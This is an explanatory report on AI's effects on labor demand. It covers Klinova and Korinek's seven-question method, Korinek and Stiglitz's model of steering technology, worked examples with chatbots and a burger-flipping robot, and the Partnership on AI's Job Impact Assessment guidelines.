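# Klinova and Korinek's "AI and Shared Prosperity" and the Partnership on AI Guidelines

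## Why should AI developers care what their products do to jobs?

Katya Klinova and Anton Korinek's *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) is a conference paper about how artificial intelligence affects workers' incomes. They want companies that build or deploy AI to work out whether a given system will raise or lower the demand for human labor, and they offer seven questions for doing so. In 2023 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, turned the idea into a checklist and a set of practices for firms, the *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*.

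Klinova headed the Partnership's work on AI, labor and the economy after earlier jobs at the United Nations and Google, according to her OECD speaker profile, *Katya Klinova*. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who turned from financial crises to AI in 2015 and now leads research at the AI company Anthropic, as Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. The paper and the guidelines are closely connected. The Partnership gave Korinek financial support for the paper, Klinova was on the staff team that wrote the guidelines, and Korinek sat on the committee that oversaw them and then endorsed the result.

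Labor demand is the amount of a given kind of work that employers want to buy at a given wage. When it falls, wages, employment or both fall. Klinova and Korinek use it as their yardstick because labor is the main asset most people have, and the only one for much of the world's population. They concede that it misses safety, scheduling, surveillance and other parts of job quality, though they expect workers in high demand to bargain for better conditions too.

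The economic case for their proposal relies on the theory of the second best, which deals with choosing the best available option when the ideal remedy is out of reach. Here the ideal remedy is to let AI make the economy as productive as possible, then costlessly redistribute money from the people who gained to the people who lost. If governments cannot do that, a technology that produces somewhat less but leads to higher pay for workers may be the better choice.

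The paper and the guidelines are linked to the idea of the "second best" through *Steering Technological Progress*, a 2020 draft by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia University, though neither uses the term. Korinek and Stiglitz use "steering" to mean deliberately influencing which technologies people develop, as opposed to redistributing income afterwards. Klinova and Korinek cite the draft for that idea, and the Partnership on AI links to it in a margin note on why the course of technological change is not predetermined.

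### Who has to adjust

Klinova and Korinek begin by pointing out a double standard. People who work on AI ethics treat an unfair or opaque system as unacceptable, yet statements demanding human-centered AI often present AI's disruption of labor markets around the world as inevitable.

Klinova and Korinek trace the difference partly to ethical theory. A deontologist, who judges conduct by whether it follows accepted rules, would say that a developer whose system breaks no rule has done nothing wrong, even if the system sets off changes across the economy that eliminate millions of jobs. A consequentialist would count those lost jobs against the developer, because consequentialists judge conduct by its results.

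Who is responsible for dealing with the disruption depends on which view people take. If developers may disrupt labor markets freely, workers have to absorb the losses and keep retraining, while governments use taxes to pay for safety nets, training programs and perhaps a universal basic income. The developers who caused the disruption have no special obligation. If disruption is a harm, the responsibility shifts to the AI industry, which must consider the effect on jobs while it is still deciding what to build.

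Someone can agree that mass displacement is a harm and still think that governments should repair it, since governments can tax and spend and AI companies cannot. A consequentialist also has to count the benefits of automation. Klinova and Korinek say that automation is not undesirable in itself and that it has raised living standards since the Industrial Revolution. They therefore need to explain why repairing the harm afterwards is not enough.

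Klinova and Korinek compare AI's effects on jobs to carbon emissions. In a free market, the price of a polluter's product leaves out the damage its emissions do, so the rest of society pays for it. Economists call this cost an externality and recommend taxing emissions until the polluter faces the full cost. Klinova and Korinek argue that where no carbon tax exists, companies still have a moral responsibility to cut emissions voluntarily. They apply the same reasoning to AI. Market prices do not reflect concerns about distribution, so a company whose product lowers labor demand does not pay for the resulting disrupted livelihoods, distressed communities and more unequal incomes. They conclude that the developer is responsible for these effects until regulation makes it pay for them.

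Klinova and Korinek return to the climate comparison to address uncertainty. Climate scientists cannot trace particular damage to particular choices about energy or waste, but nobody takes that as permission to be reckless. Klinova and Korinek think that not knowing the exact labor market effects doesn't excuse AI developers either.

### Choosing a technology with and without transfers

Korinek and Stiglitz give the missing reason mathematically. In their baseline model, people own factors of production, such as capital or labor of different skill levels, and a competitive firm hires these factors to produce output F(ℓ; A), where ℓ is the amount of each factor and A is the state of technology. They then imagine a social planner who wants to maximize a weighted sum of everyone's welfare.

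Suppose first that the planner can move money between people at no cost. The planner first chooses the technology that maximizes output, where a small change in either direction adds nothing (F_A = 0), and then divides the output so that an extra dollar does the same weighted good whoever receives it. The choice of technology therefore doesn't depend on who earns what under it.

Without transfers, each person lives on what their factors of production earn, and the planner can change the distribution only through the choice of technology. The planner considers how each possible change in technology would affect each person's earnings, giving more weight to a dollar gained or lost by someone poorer. The planner settles on the technology at which the weighted gains and losses from any further small change cancel out. This choice generally doesn't maximize output.

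In this model, the output curve is flat at its peak, where F_A = 0, so a small step away from the peak reduces production very little, while the effect on people's pay grows in proportion to the step. A planner who cannot use transfers and values an extra dollar more when it goes to a poor person will therefore want some steering whenever a technology shifts pay between rich and poor. Large steps may not be worthwhile, because the lost output grows faster than the gain in pay.

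Korinek and Stiglitz give a political and a psychological reason for assuming that transfers are unavailable: voters and governments may not sustain very large transfers, and jobs provide identity, pride and meaning as well as income. They treat the case with no transfers as a benchmark and place real policymakers somewhere between it and the ideal. The transfers needed could become very large. In the most extreme of three scenarios in Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, labor's share of US income drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. Restoring the old share through taxes would require transferring 15 percent of national income every year, although the economy in that scenario would also be growing by 15 percent a year.

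A profit-seeking firm will not make the planner's choice by itself, so Korinek and Stiglitz derive the tax that would lead it there:

τ = −F_ℓA · Cov(u′(c), ℓ)

The 2020 draft writes out the last term in full, while Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) write it as a covariance in a later version of *Steering Technological Progress*. The symbols mean the following.

- τ is the tax on turning the technology dial up by one unit. A negative τ is a subsidy.
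- F_ℓA is the change in a factor's pay when the dial turns up. (F_ℓ alone is what one more unit of the factor adds to output, which in a competitive market is also what the factor earns.)
- u′(c) is the extra welfare a person gets from a little more consumption, c. It is high for the poor and low for the rich.
- ℓ, inside the covariance, is how much of the factor each person owns.
- Cov is the covariance across people. It is positive when the owners of a factor tend to be the people who most need another dollar.

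The planner works this out for each factor and adds up the results. Low-paid labor has a positive covariance, so the planner subsidizes a technology that raises its pay. Capital owned mostly by the rich has a negative covariance, so the planner taxes a technology that raises only the return on capital. If everyone got the same benefit from an extra dollar, the covariance and the tax would both be zero. Free transfers bring this about when the planner weights people equally. The sign of the result is more useful than its size because the units of welfare are arbitrary.

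Korinek and Stiglitz also apply the model to automation, with A as the share of tasks that machines perform. An unregulated market automates the share that maximizes output. A planner who cannot redistribute income automates less the more weight it gives workers. Inventing new tasks for people also lowers the automated share, so automating less need not mean restricting machines.

### An example with two technologies

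A small example, with numbers invented for this report, shows how much depends on transfers. An economy has one worker, one owner and two available technologies. Under X, the worker earns 20 and the owner 80. Under Y, the worker earns 30 and the owner 65. X produces 100 in total and Y only 95, so an unregulated market picks X.

In this example, each person's welfare is the logarithm of their income, so a one percent rise in income does everyone the same amount of good. Under X, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to the worker as to the owner. The planner gives their welfare equal weight and, where transfers are possible, transfers the amount that maximizes total welfare. The table shows what each person ends up with.

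| Transfers from owner to worker | Under X: worker, owner | Under Y: worker, owner | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 50, 50 | 47.5, 47.5 | X |
| A tenth of the money lost on the way | 46, 51.1 | 44.3, 49.2 | X |
| Half of the money lost on the way | 30, 60 | 31.3, 62.5 | Y |
| Impossible | 20, 80 | 30, 65 | Y |

If transfers lose nothing, X is better because its larger total leaves more to share. This changes little if a tenth is lost, since under X the planner takes about 29 from the owner and 26 reaches the worker. If half is lost, the planner has to take 20 from the owner under X to give the worker 10, whereas under Y the worker already receives most of that money as wages. X is the better technology until the loss reaches one third, after which Y is better.

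With no transfers, moving from X to Y raises the worker's income by half and cuts the owner's by about a fifth, so total welfare rises although total output falls. Whether Y is better depends on the planner's values. A planner who simply added up dollars would choose X in every row. In the last row, a planner who gave the owner's welfare more than about twice the weight of the worker's would also choose X.

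### How far the carbon comparison holds

In the baseline model of Korinek and Stiglitz, the unregulated market is Pareto efficient, which means that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Pollution makes a market inefficient. When a factory emits too much carbon, the damage to others exceeds what the factory would give up by emitting less, so a cut combined with compensation could leave everybody better off. In the example above, however, the worker's loss under X comes with a larger gain for the owner. Economists call this kind of effect, which occurs through wages, a pecuniary externality. In a competitive market with no other flaws, it redistributes income without wasting any.

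So in the baseline model the case for steering rests on distribution, and specifically on the view that a dollar matters more to the worker than to the owner. A planner would choose the market result if they gave the most weight to the people who least need another dollar. Under X, that means counting the owner four times as heavily as the worker. Few people would defend those weights, but they are consistent with efficiency. Klinova and Korinek are fairly open about this. They don't commit to a particular way of adding up welfare, and say only that their results matter to anyone averse to inequality. But when they call the costs of job loss "akin to environmental externalities," they claim more than the baseline model can support.

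Gains and losses passed on through prices and wages cancel out in dollars, but not in welfare unless someone can transfer money from the people who gain to the people who lose. Economists usually set these pecuniary effects aside because they assume the government can deal with distribution separately, but that assumption is in dispute here.

The third row of the table extends the reply to a case where half of every transfer is lost. If the government redistributes anyway, Y leaves both the worker and the owner better off than X does. Choosing X is wasteful in much the same sense as pollution, because its extra output comes with larger transfers and larger losses from them. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in the newest version of *Steering Technological Progress*, find more generally that the less efficient the safety net is, the greater the benefit of steering. A critic who trusts the tax system,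 or who sees nothing wrong with the market's distribution, can still reject the conclusion.

The comparison also gets stronger when the economy has flaws that the baseline model leaves out. Some of the harms that Klinova and Korinek list do not occur through wages. Layoffs that break up families and communities, or contribute to what researchers call "deaths of despair," hurt people who had no part in the employment contract, much as smoke does.

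Outside their baseline case, Korinek and Stiglitz find that firms have reason to choose technologies that make workers easier to replace, even when this lowers productivity somewhat, because replaceable workers have less bargaining power. They add that firms take too little account of the meaning and satisfaction people get from work, since the market does not price these properly. Public policy adds another bias by taxing labor more heavily than capital, which rewards labor-saving inventions beyond what their productivity justifies. The obvious way to correct that bias, though, is to change the tax code rather than rely on developers to act conscientiously.

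In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) makes a broader argument of this kind. He accepts that competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment and innovate, but argues that the direction of their work can be systematically distorted. Where he is right, the direction of technology is a market failure, as carbon emissions are, and the case for changing it does not depend on how much anyone dislikes inequality.

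## How does the paper judge whether an AI system helps or harms workers?

A developer who accepts some responsibility for jobs still has to work out which systems raise labor demand and which lower it. Klinova and Korinek show that developers can tell very little about this from whether a tool is described as "augmenting" people instead of replacing them. AI companies often suggest building augmenting tools, and Klinova and Korinek do prefer that goal to measuring progress by how well AI automates people away.

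### Why "augmenting" is not enough

Labor-augmenting technology lets each worker produce more per hour. In Klinova and Korinek's example, an AI tool raises output per hour by 10 percent. The firm can then make the same amount with 9.1 percent fewer workers, since 1/1.1 is about 0.909 (they round the cut to 10 percent). It may lay those workers off if it cannot sell more than before, but it may keep everyone or even hire if it lowers its price and customers buy a lot more.

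The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose that wages are the firm's only cost, that pay per hour stays the same, and that customers get the whole saving. The price falls to 1/1.1 of its old level, sales grow by a factor of 1.1^ε, and each unit takes 1/1.1 as much labor. Employment therefore changes by a factor of

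1.1^ε / 1.1 = 1.1^(ε−1)

The same tool reduces employment by 4.7 percent when the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, leaves it unchanged at 1, and raises it by 10 percent at 2. Only the customers' response to price differs between the three cases.

Most firms have costs besides wages, which makes job growth harder. If wages are half of all costs, the same tool cuts total costs by only 4.5 percent, and the elasticity has to be slightly above 2 before employment grows. A firm with little competition might also keep the saving as profit, and then it would sell no more than before.

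Korinek and Stiglitz find a similar problem across the whole economy. They consider a planner who must trade off the productivity of labor against the productivity of capital. With equal amounts of labor and capital, the wage relative to the return on capital is (a_L/a_K)^ρ, where a_L and a_K are the productivity of labor and capital. The exponent ρ is negative when the two are "gross complements," meaning that firms cannot easily swap one for the other, which Korinek and Stiglitz consider the more realistic case. If ρ is −1, doubling the productivity of capital doubles wages relative to the return on capital, while doubling the productivity of labor halves them. A planner who wants higher wages will therefore favor technology that makes capital more productive.

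The reason is that more productive workers act like a larger supply of labor, which lowers the price of each unit. But in this model, with capital fixed, a small gain in labor's productivity lowers the wage itself only if the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), is below capital's share of income. If labor earns 60 percent of income, the threshold is 0.4. With ρ at −1, the elasticity is 0.5, so wages would still rise a little.

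A tool can also lower pay by making a skill less scarce. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a system that guides untrained people through aircraft repairs. Airlines might hire more mechanics because each one gets more done, but they would stop paying for expertise they no longer need. Acemoglu and his coauthors distinguish five kinds of technological change and regard only one, the creation of new tasks that require new human expertise, as unambiguously good for workers.

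Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of important patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, then used US Social Security records to follow individual workers' earnings between 1981 and 2016. They call a technology labor-saving if it relates to an occupation's routine tasks and labor-augmenting if it relates to the non-routine ones. In the November 2025 revision, moving from the median to the 90th percentile of exposure to labor-saving technology is associated with a 4.6 percent fall in the total wages paid to an occupation within an industry over ten years. The same increase in exposure to labor-augmenting technology is associated with a 9.1 percent rise, mostly because employers hire more people.

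Workers already in those jobs lose in both cases. Over five years, the same increase in exposure lowers their earnings by 2.2 to 2.9 percent if the technology is labor-saving and by 1 to 1.7 percent if it is labor-augmenting. New entrants earn more after labor-augmenting innovations, while older and better-paid workers lose the most. Kogan and colleagues think that new tools reduce the value of skills people learned on the old ones. Their estimates compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, so they leave out benefits shared across an industry, which a separate part of the study does find. The data also end years before today's AI systems. Still, the results show that demand for an occupation can rise while the people now in it earn less, so labor demand is an incomplete yardstick.

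### The seven questions

Klinova and Korinek use seven questions instead of the label. They want the questions to capture general equilibrium effects, which are a system's effects after prices, wages and workers across the economy have adjusted to it. The questions are for people with no training in economics, who are supposed to judge the direction and rough size of these effects rather than estimate them exactly. Klinova and Korinek try the questions on customer service chatbots and on driverless grocery delivery vehicles, which a few startups were piloting in 2021.

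1. Which types of workers will the system displace, and where? Chatbots displace customer service agents, with major centers in the United States, India and the Philippines. Most of these are formal jobs with predictable hours and pay. Driverless vehicles displace couriers, who are often gig workers with precarious incomes and a high risk of injury. They also replace the unpaid work of households that fetch their own groceries.

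2. For which types of workers will it create demand, and where? Chatbots need engineers, salespeople and product managers, mostly graduates in a few places. There will probably be fewer of these jobs than the chatbots eliminate, since one developer can serve many companies. Vehicle makers need similar staff, but grocery stores also need "pickers" to assemble and load orders. Picking takes about the same skills as delivery and may be safer.

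3. Will lower prices or better quality increase sales, and will that create jobs? A company that saves money on support may cut its prices and hire somewhat more staff in general, though not many more support agents. Cheaper delivery leads households to order more deliveries, which means more work for pickers, but people buy about the same amount of food.

4. What happens to suppliers? A company with chatbots needs fewer workstations and less office space, although higher sales would increase its other purchases. Grocery suppliers see little change.

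5. What happens to companies selling substitutes? Competitors of the company with chatbots may lose customers and cut jobs. If fewer people travel to grocery stores, car sales and public transport may suffer.

6. What happens to complementary products, which people buy alongside the company's own? Klinova and Korinek expect no significant effect from chatbots. Small vendors outside grocery stores may lose some passing trade.

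7. How will wages adjust? Displaced workers eventually find other jobs, which raises total output, but they push down wages as they compete for them. Workers in greater demand get raises.

Klinova and Korinek conclude that chatbots will put downward pressure on unskilled workers' wages and benefit AI engineers and owners of capital, so inequality will probably increase. They expect driverless delivery to shift income in the same direction, but with smaller losses for workers because many drivers can become pickers.

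The verdict on delivery is less certain than it looks because it depends on how much orders grow. Suppose that each order takes half an hour to pick and half an hour to deliver. If driverless vehicles take over the deliveries, couriers and pickers together will have less work unless orders at least double. Orders could more than double if enough households stop doing their own shopping, and demand for unskilled labor would then rise. Klinova and Korinek mention that picking jobs might outnumber the lost delivery jobs, but they don't estimate how likely this is.

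### Putting numbers on a burger robot

The seven questions cover five channels: direct effects, product demand, suppliers, other companies' products, and wages. Korinek's *How innovation affects labor markets* (2022) shows how a company could estimate each one from figures its accountants and financial planners already collect. His example is a fictional fast-food chain with $8 billion in annual sales. It employs 200,000 unskilled workers at $20,000 a year and 2,000 graduates at $100,000, and spends $1 billion on food and $2 billion on its restaurants.

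The chain introduces a burger-flipping robot that lets it produce the same amount of food with 10 percent fewer restaurant workers. It hires 500 more graduates to develop and maintain the technology. It also cuts prices by 4 percent and expects to sell 11.1 percent more food, which implies a price elasticity of demand of about 2.8.

| Channel | Calculation | Unskilled jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 10 percent of 200,000 workers | −20,000 |
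| Product demand | 11.1 percent more sales turns 180,000 workers into 200,000 | +20,000 |
| Suppliers | 11.1 percent more than the 23,000 workers who produce the chain's food | +2,600 |
| Competitors | Other chains lose $593 million in sales | −16,500 |
| Net change | | −13,900 |

The supplier estimate assumes that 46 percent of the money spent on food pays for farm labor. Korinek also assumes that two thirds of the chain's new sales would otherwise have gone to competitors. Competitors still use the old amount of labor per meal, so each sale that moves to the chain with the robot reduces the total amount of work.

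The rest of the economy now has to absorb 13,900 unskilled workers and give up 500 graduates. To estimate what this does to wages, Korinek uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which each group's share of national income stays constant. He sets the share at 26 percent for unskilled workers and 34 percent for skilled ones. The total wages of each group then change as follows:

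- Unskilled: −(0.74 × 13,900 × $20,000) − (0.34 × 500 × $100,000) = −$223 million
- Skilled: (0.66 × 500 × $100,000) + (0.26 × 13,900 × $20,000) = +$105 million

These changes are spread across all unskilled and skilled workers in the economy. The chain itself employs as many unskilled people as before, so it would report no harm if it looked only at its own payroll.

The result depends heavily on where the new customers come from. With Korinek's other numbers unchanged, the robot adds unskilled jobs on balance if less than about a tenth of the new sales come from competitors. In a variant with fiercer competition, where five sixths of the new sales come from competitors, those competitors lose 20,600 jobs instead of 16,500. In another variant, every chain copies the robot for free, so no chain can use it to win customers from another. The industry and its suppliers then lose 35,600 unskilled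 jobs, compared with a net loss of 13,900 in the original example.

The wage totals leave out customers' savings and the pay that displaced workers lose while they look for new jobs. A 4 percent price cut saves customers $320 million on the meals they already buy, and some of those customers are unskilled workers. Korinek's separate formula for the lost pay is wU/(γ + r), where U is the number of displaced workers, w is their annual wage, γ is the yearly rate at which they find work and r is the discount rate. If the search takes six months on average (γ = 2) and r is 5 percent, the 13,900 workers together lose about $136 million once, in addition to the lasting fall in wages.

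### Call centers after the chatbots arrived

Chatbots are much better than they were in 2021, so there is now some evidence on the first of the two cases. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that global call center employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, after no such declines in earlier readings back to 2009. The decline began in high-income countries.

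In the Philippines, one of the places Klinova and Korinek named, employment in contact centers and related business services grew by contrast. The economist JC Punongbayan notes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that they added about 60,000 workers, for a total of 1.68 million. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, attributes the total to the industry's own association.

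Both can be true if work is moving to cheaper countries while the total amount of work worldwide shrinks. AI may encourage the move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily once language is less of a barrier. The seven questions would have different answers for a translation tool that helps an agent in Manila serve a customer in Ohio than for a chatbot that replaces the agent.

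Neither headcount isolates the effect of AI. Punongbayan points out that firms can cut some positions while expanding others, and that Philippine hiring might have been stronger without automation. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also be holding back expansion in the Philippines. The Straits Times cites research in which AI assistance helped support agents resolve 15 percent more issues per hour. At that rate, a fixed number of issues would take 13 percent fewer agents, but employment totals don't show how many issues there would have been without AI.

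Revelio Labs provides stronger evidence by comparing call centers with other office work in middle-income countries. The two followed similar trends before ChatGPT came out, but afterwards call centers stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slump in office hiring is therefore an unlikely explanation, though something else specific to call centers could still be responsible.

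Klinova and Korinek's verdict was about inequality, so the pay of people who leave call centers is more relevant than headcounts. Revelio Labs finds that in middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of those who move to other work reach technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. That fits the prediction that displaced agents will have to compete for worse-paid work, but some of these people left for reasons unrelated to AI.

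### Limits of the method

Klinova and Korinek call their questions an early attempt. They are least confident about effects that spread through trade and global supply chains, and they note that basic researchers face extra uncertainty because others may use their work in many ways. They suggest weighting each effect by how uncertain it is. Korinek later adds that a company trying to avoid harming workers should give more weight to workers' possible losses than to their possible gains. Neither paper specifies how large the weights should be, and in a case like the burger robot, they could determine whether the system is judged to help or harm workers.

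Labor demand also fails to capture job quality. Klinova and Korinek imagine AI replacing 1 million good jobs with 3.5 million jobs that pay the same but are precarious or dehumanizing. Labor demand would rise sharply, yet they think it would be hard to call this a gain for workers. The Partnership on AI's guidelines address job quality directly.

The approach also assumes that people earn their living mainly by working. Klinova and Korinek expect this to hold in the short and medium run, but they do not rule out a future in which machines replace all labor and people are far better off. Developers would then be responsible for finding ways other than wages to share the gains. In their 2026 version of the steering model, Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology makes labor less valuable, the benefits of steering first grow and then, past a certain point, decline, and the best policy relies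 more on redistribution.

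## What do the Partnership on AI guidelines ask firms to do?

The guidelines began as a plan for measurable targets. In *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, an agenda the Partnership on AI published in May 2021, staff and outside researchers proposed that AI companies adopt "shared prosperity targets." A company would commit to creating good jobs and not destroying them, and outsiders could check its progress. Several influential organizations had already published principles about AI benefiting everyone, but the Partnership knew of none that had turned them into verifiable targets.

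The Partnership borrowed the idea from carbon targets. Klinova explained why at a 2021 seminar, transcribed in GovAI's *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*. It is very hard to predict how one company's investment will affect the climate, so people track the company's emissions as a proxy, and Klinova wanted a similar proxy for jobs. Targets would also help companies prove that their tools really benefit workers. Any vendor could call its product "worker augmenting," she noted, even if the product tracked people's movements and kept them from taking breaks.

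One candidate measure was labor's share, a company's wage bill divided by the value it adds. The Partnership on AI thought this figure could mislead. High executive pay can hide what happens to everyone else, a company can move its worst-paid work to contractors, and an AI developer may affect far more jobs at its customers than on its own payroll. The Partnership therefore wanted to break the figure down by group and include suppliers and customers, but left open how far a company's responsibility should extend. Robert Seamans, a business professor at New York University who commented on the proposal at the GovAI seminar, warned that measuring something is harder than calling it measurable, and Klinova agreed that the measurement work still had to be done.

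### What workers said about AI

The Partnership also needed to know which aspects of job quality mattered most to workers. Stephanie Bell, a research fellow there, studied 78 people who used AI in their jobs. Twenty were customer service agents in India and 17 were warehouse workers in the United States. The other 41 were data annotators in a country in sub-Saharan Africa, who labeled images and videos for training AI. *AI and Job Quality* (Bell, 2022) draws on diaries the 78 workers kept between November 2021 and March 2022 and on interviews with 47 of them.

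Managers' decisions mattered a great deal. The agents in India used software that suggested answers during calls and warned them when a conversation sounded tense. Some employers let agents ignore this advice. Others expected them to almost always follow it, or used the software's scores in performance reviews. Agents who could use their own judgment felt more in control of their work.

Most annotators liked a tool that finished their outlines, although correcting its mistakes was frustrating, and some missed work they had thought of as a craft. Warehouse workers valued robots that saved them miles of walking. One worker described software that timed her whole shift, including trips to the bathroom. She and some of her colleagues gave up safe lifting techniques to keep pace, because falling behind often got people fired. At all three sites, workers largely agreed that AI had made their jobs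 less intellectually challenging, contrary to what optimists about creative, AI-assisted work expect.

Bell also found that employers were missing useful ideas. One annotator wanted to set aside the images the tool got wrong and correct them in one batch, but thought suggesting this was not part of the job.

The study is better evidence of how AI can help or harm workers than of how often it does. More than half the participants worked for one company, which was developing the annotation tools and introduced its employees to the researchers. Those employees were testing the tools without the strict targets their colleagues faced, so their experience may have been unusually good.

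The Partnership on AI's June 2023 guidelines contain 32 recommended practices and 28 signals, which are features of an AI system that may be early signs of benefit or harm to workers. They contain no targets, although the Partnership was developing targets when Bell's study came out in September 2022. The guidelines include no explanation for the change.

### The Job Impact Assessment

The signals form a checklist, the Job Impact Assessment. Ten indicate opportunities and 18 indicate risks. The table groups them by subject.

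| Subject | Opportunity if the system may... | Risk if the system may... |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs exist, and where | create new paid tasks; suit lower-income places; open the labor market to more people | eliminate core tasks; shift tasks to worse-paid or precarious jobs; shift tasks to higher- or lower-skilled jobs; move jobs away from places with few |
| Who gets the gains | bring widely shared benefits; raise productivity; support an egalitarian labor market; raise the revenue share of workers and society | concentrate markets; predict the lowest wage a worker will accept |
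| How developers build it | meet a need workers identified; involve workers throughout development | rely on badly treated outsourced labor; use training data without consent or pay |
| Daily working life | improve job quality or satisfaction | speed up work without other changes; make schedules less predictable; cut breaks; make tasks harder; monitor workers closely; reduce autonomy, mentorship or satisfaction |
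| Decisions about people | | influence hiring and pay; discriminate |

The assessors go through the whole list with the workers the system may affect, including people who might want such jobs in future. They mark a signal as present if its likelihood is above zero, and record their reasons. They work out which groups gain and lose, and how this may change over time. Where interests conflict, the Partnership on AI gives priority to the more vulnerable group with the least power. Finally, the assessors repeat the exercise for upstream and downstream markets, to cover effects on suppliers, competitors and clients.

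Because even a remote possibility counts as a signal, a firm can't easily dismiss a risk as speculative. But remote possibilities and near certainties count equally, so the number of signals is a poor measure of how harmful a system is.

Two signals are more measurable than the others. A system triggers the core-task signal if it eliminates a significant share of a job's tasks. The Partnership considers anything above 10 percent significant enough to warrant attention, but doesn't explain why it chose that figure. Assessors weight tasks by their importance to the final output, so a tool that takes over hours of form-filling may count for less than one that makes a few crucial decisions. The distinction between core and peripheral tasks partly reflects Bell's research, in which workers often welcomed the automation of peripheral ones.

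The other signal is workers' share of revenue, the percentage of an organization's revenue spent on wages and benefits, excluding those of top executives. The Partnership treats it as a very strong sign that a system will advance shared prosperity if this share is expected to hold steady or rise, and as a very strong sign of harm if it is expected to fall. A company that needs fewer hours of work could maintain the share by raising pay or by shortening the work week without cutting pay.

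In Korinek's burger robot example, the chain's payroll rises slightly, from $4.2 billion to $4.25 billion, but its revenue grows faster, so workers' share falls from 52.5 to about 49.8 percent. This drop correctly signals harm that does not appear in the chain's own headcount. However, the share would fall just as much if none of the new customers came from competitors, in which case the robot would add unskilled jobs across the economy. Only the repeat assessment of other markets could distinguish the two cases.

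### Assessing a customer service chatbot

Suppose a company introduces a chatbot that answers routine questions and passes the rest to human agents. The Partnership on AI uses customer service as an example in three of its risk signals:

- Automated support can shift paid tasks to customers, who do them for free.
- The developer may have trained the system on agents' keystrokes and recorded calls without their consent or without paying them.
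- The chatbot takes the easy, emotionally neutral requests, so agents spend more of their day on difficult ones.

The chatbot would probably trigger at least four more. Answering questions is a core task of the job, and the chatbot may well take over more than 10 percent of it. Some of the remaining work moves to engineers, whose jobs most agents cannot easily move into. If the call center is in a town with few other employers, the chatbot also removes jobs that the town has little to replace. New agents also lose the simple calls they could learn from.

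The opportunity signals depend more on what the company does. Faster or cheaper service could count as a widely shared benefit, and maintaining the chatbot creates some new paid tasks. The Partnership tells assessors to mark the productivity signal as absent if the gains are too small or do not reach customers. In its 2021 agenda, the Partnership listed automated support agents among "so-so technologies," which displace workers without making the economy much more productive. Today's chatbots fit that description less obviously. If the company cuts payroll while sales stay the same, workers' share of revenue falls.

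A different product for the same call center could do much better. Software that warned agents about angry callers or helped calm the conversation would meet a need that the agents in Bell's study had identified. They also liked a program that logged callers' details automatically, because it reduced the strain on their eyes and wrists and left the core of the job to them.

Many companies hire contractors to run their call centers. In that case the lost jobs would not appear on the company's own payroll, but the assessors would find them when they looked at its suppliers.

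### Why benefits do not cancel out harms

In their chatbot analysis, Klinova and Korinek reach an overall judgment about wages and inequality. The Job Impact Assessment instead produces a list of risks, and the firm has to plan how to mitigate each one, however large the benefits are. The Partnership on AI "strongly" opposes the idea of a "net benefit" to shared prosperity, because the groups that benefit are usually not the ones that are harmed.

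This rule follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of standards for how companies should prevent and remedy abuses. Under it, firms address the most severe risks first and consider likelihood second. They judge severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to put right. Mitigation can mean removing the risk, making the harm less severe or compensating people. If no effective mitigation is available, the Partnership sees a strong argument for changing the plans but does not automatically rule them out.

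Klinova and Korinek also ask which workers gain and lose, and where, but they still weigh the effects against each other. In its 2021 agenda, the Partnership on AI took a middle position, calling a net gain in good jobs necessary but insufficient.

A firm might have to choose between two systems that each displace 1,000 workers, one of which creates 3,000 similar jobs nearby and the other 50. Klinova and Korinek's method clearly favors the first. Under the guidelines, the two systems may have the same signals, because both eliminate core tasks and create new ones, and the firm would owe the displaced workers a plan in either case. The assessors would record the difference in jobs created when they analyzed who gains and loses, but they have no rule for how much weight to give it.

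In return, a favorable total does not hide what happens to the 1,000 workers. Assessors also don't have to decide how many extra jobs would make up for constant surveillance or lost breaks, and they can start without forecasting wages across the economy. But the checklist gives them no way to tell whether a system is worth building once there are plans to address its risks, and it has no signal for the harm of not building something useful.

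Compensation brings the two approaches closer together. Section one's case for steering rests on the assumption that governments cannot easily move money from winners to losers. A firm that fully compensates the people it displaces makes that transfer itself, and a system with large overall gains leaves more money for it. The Partnership on AI leaves public redistribution, such as a universal basic income, outside the scope of the guidelines, but its rule on mitigation brings in some redistribution by firms. It also recommends Korinek's method for estimating how severe the effects on wages and employment could be.

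The Partnership does some weighing of gains against losses. It describes a system's overall impact as a "sum total" of changes in many factors, and suggests calculating consumer gains per job lost. It cites US tire tariffs that cost consumers about $0.9 million for each job saved, and doubts that such a price is worth paying. These comparisons can inform a debate about whether to go ahead, but the firm still has a duty to the people who lose.

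### The most demanding practices

After the assessment, the Partnership on AI recommends 15 practices for organizations that create AI and 17 for those that use it. Many appear on both lists, including testing for discrimination, explaining systems to workers and letting people opt out of data collection. The Partnership calls the lists "starter sets" because some of the practices come from theories that nobody has yet applied.

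Both kinds of organization should publicly commit to identifying, disclosing and mitigating severe risks to the labor market. Each chooses its own threshold for "severe," but has to explain the choice and name the outsiders it consulted. Alternatively, it can disclose every risk signal for any system above a simpler threshold. The Partnership gives these figures only as illustrations:

| Organization | Disclose all risk signals if... |
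|---|---|
| AI-creating | the expected return is more than 10 times the investment, or training compute and data work cost over $1 million |
| AI-using | the expected return is more than 10 times the investment, or several smaller systems together cut costs or raise revenue by over 5 percent |

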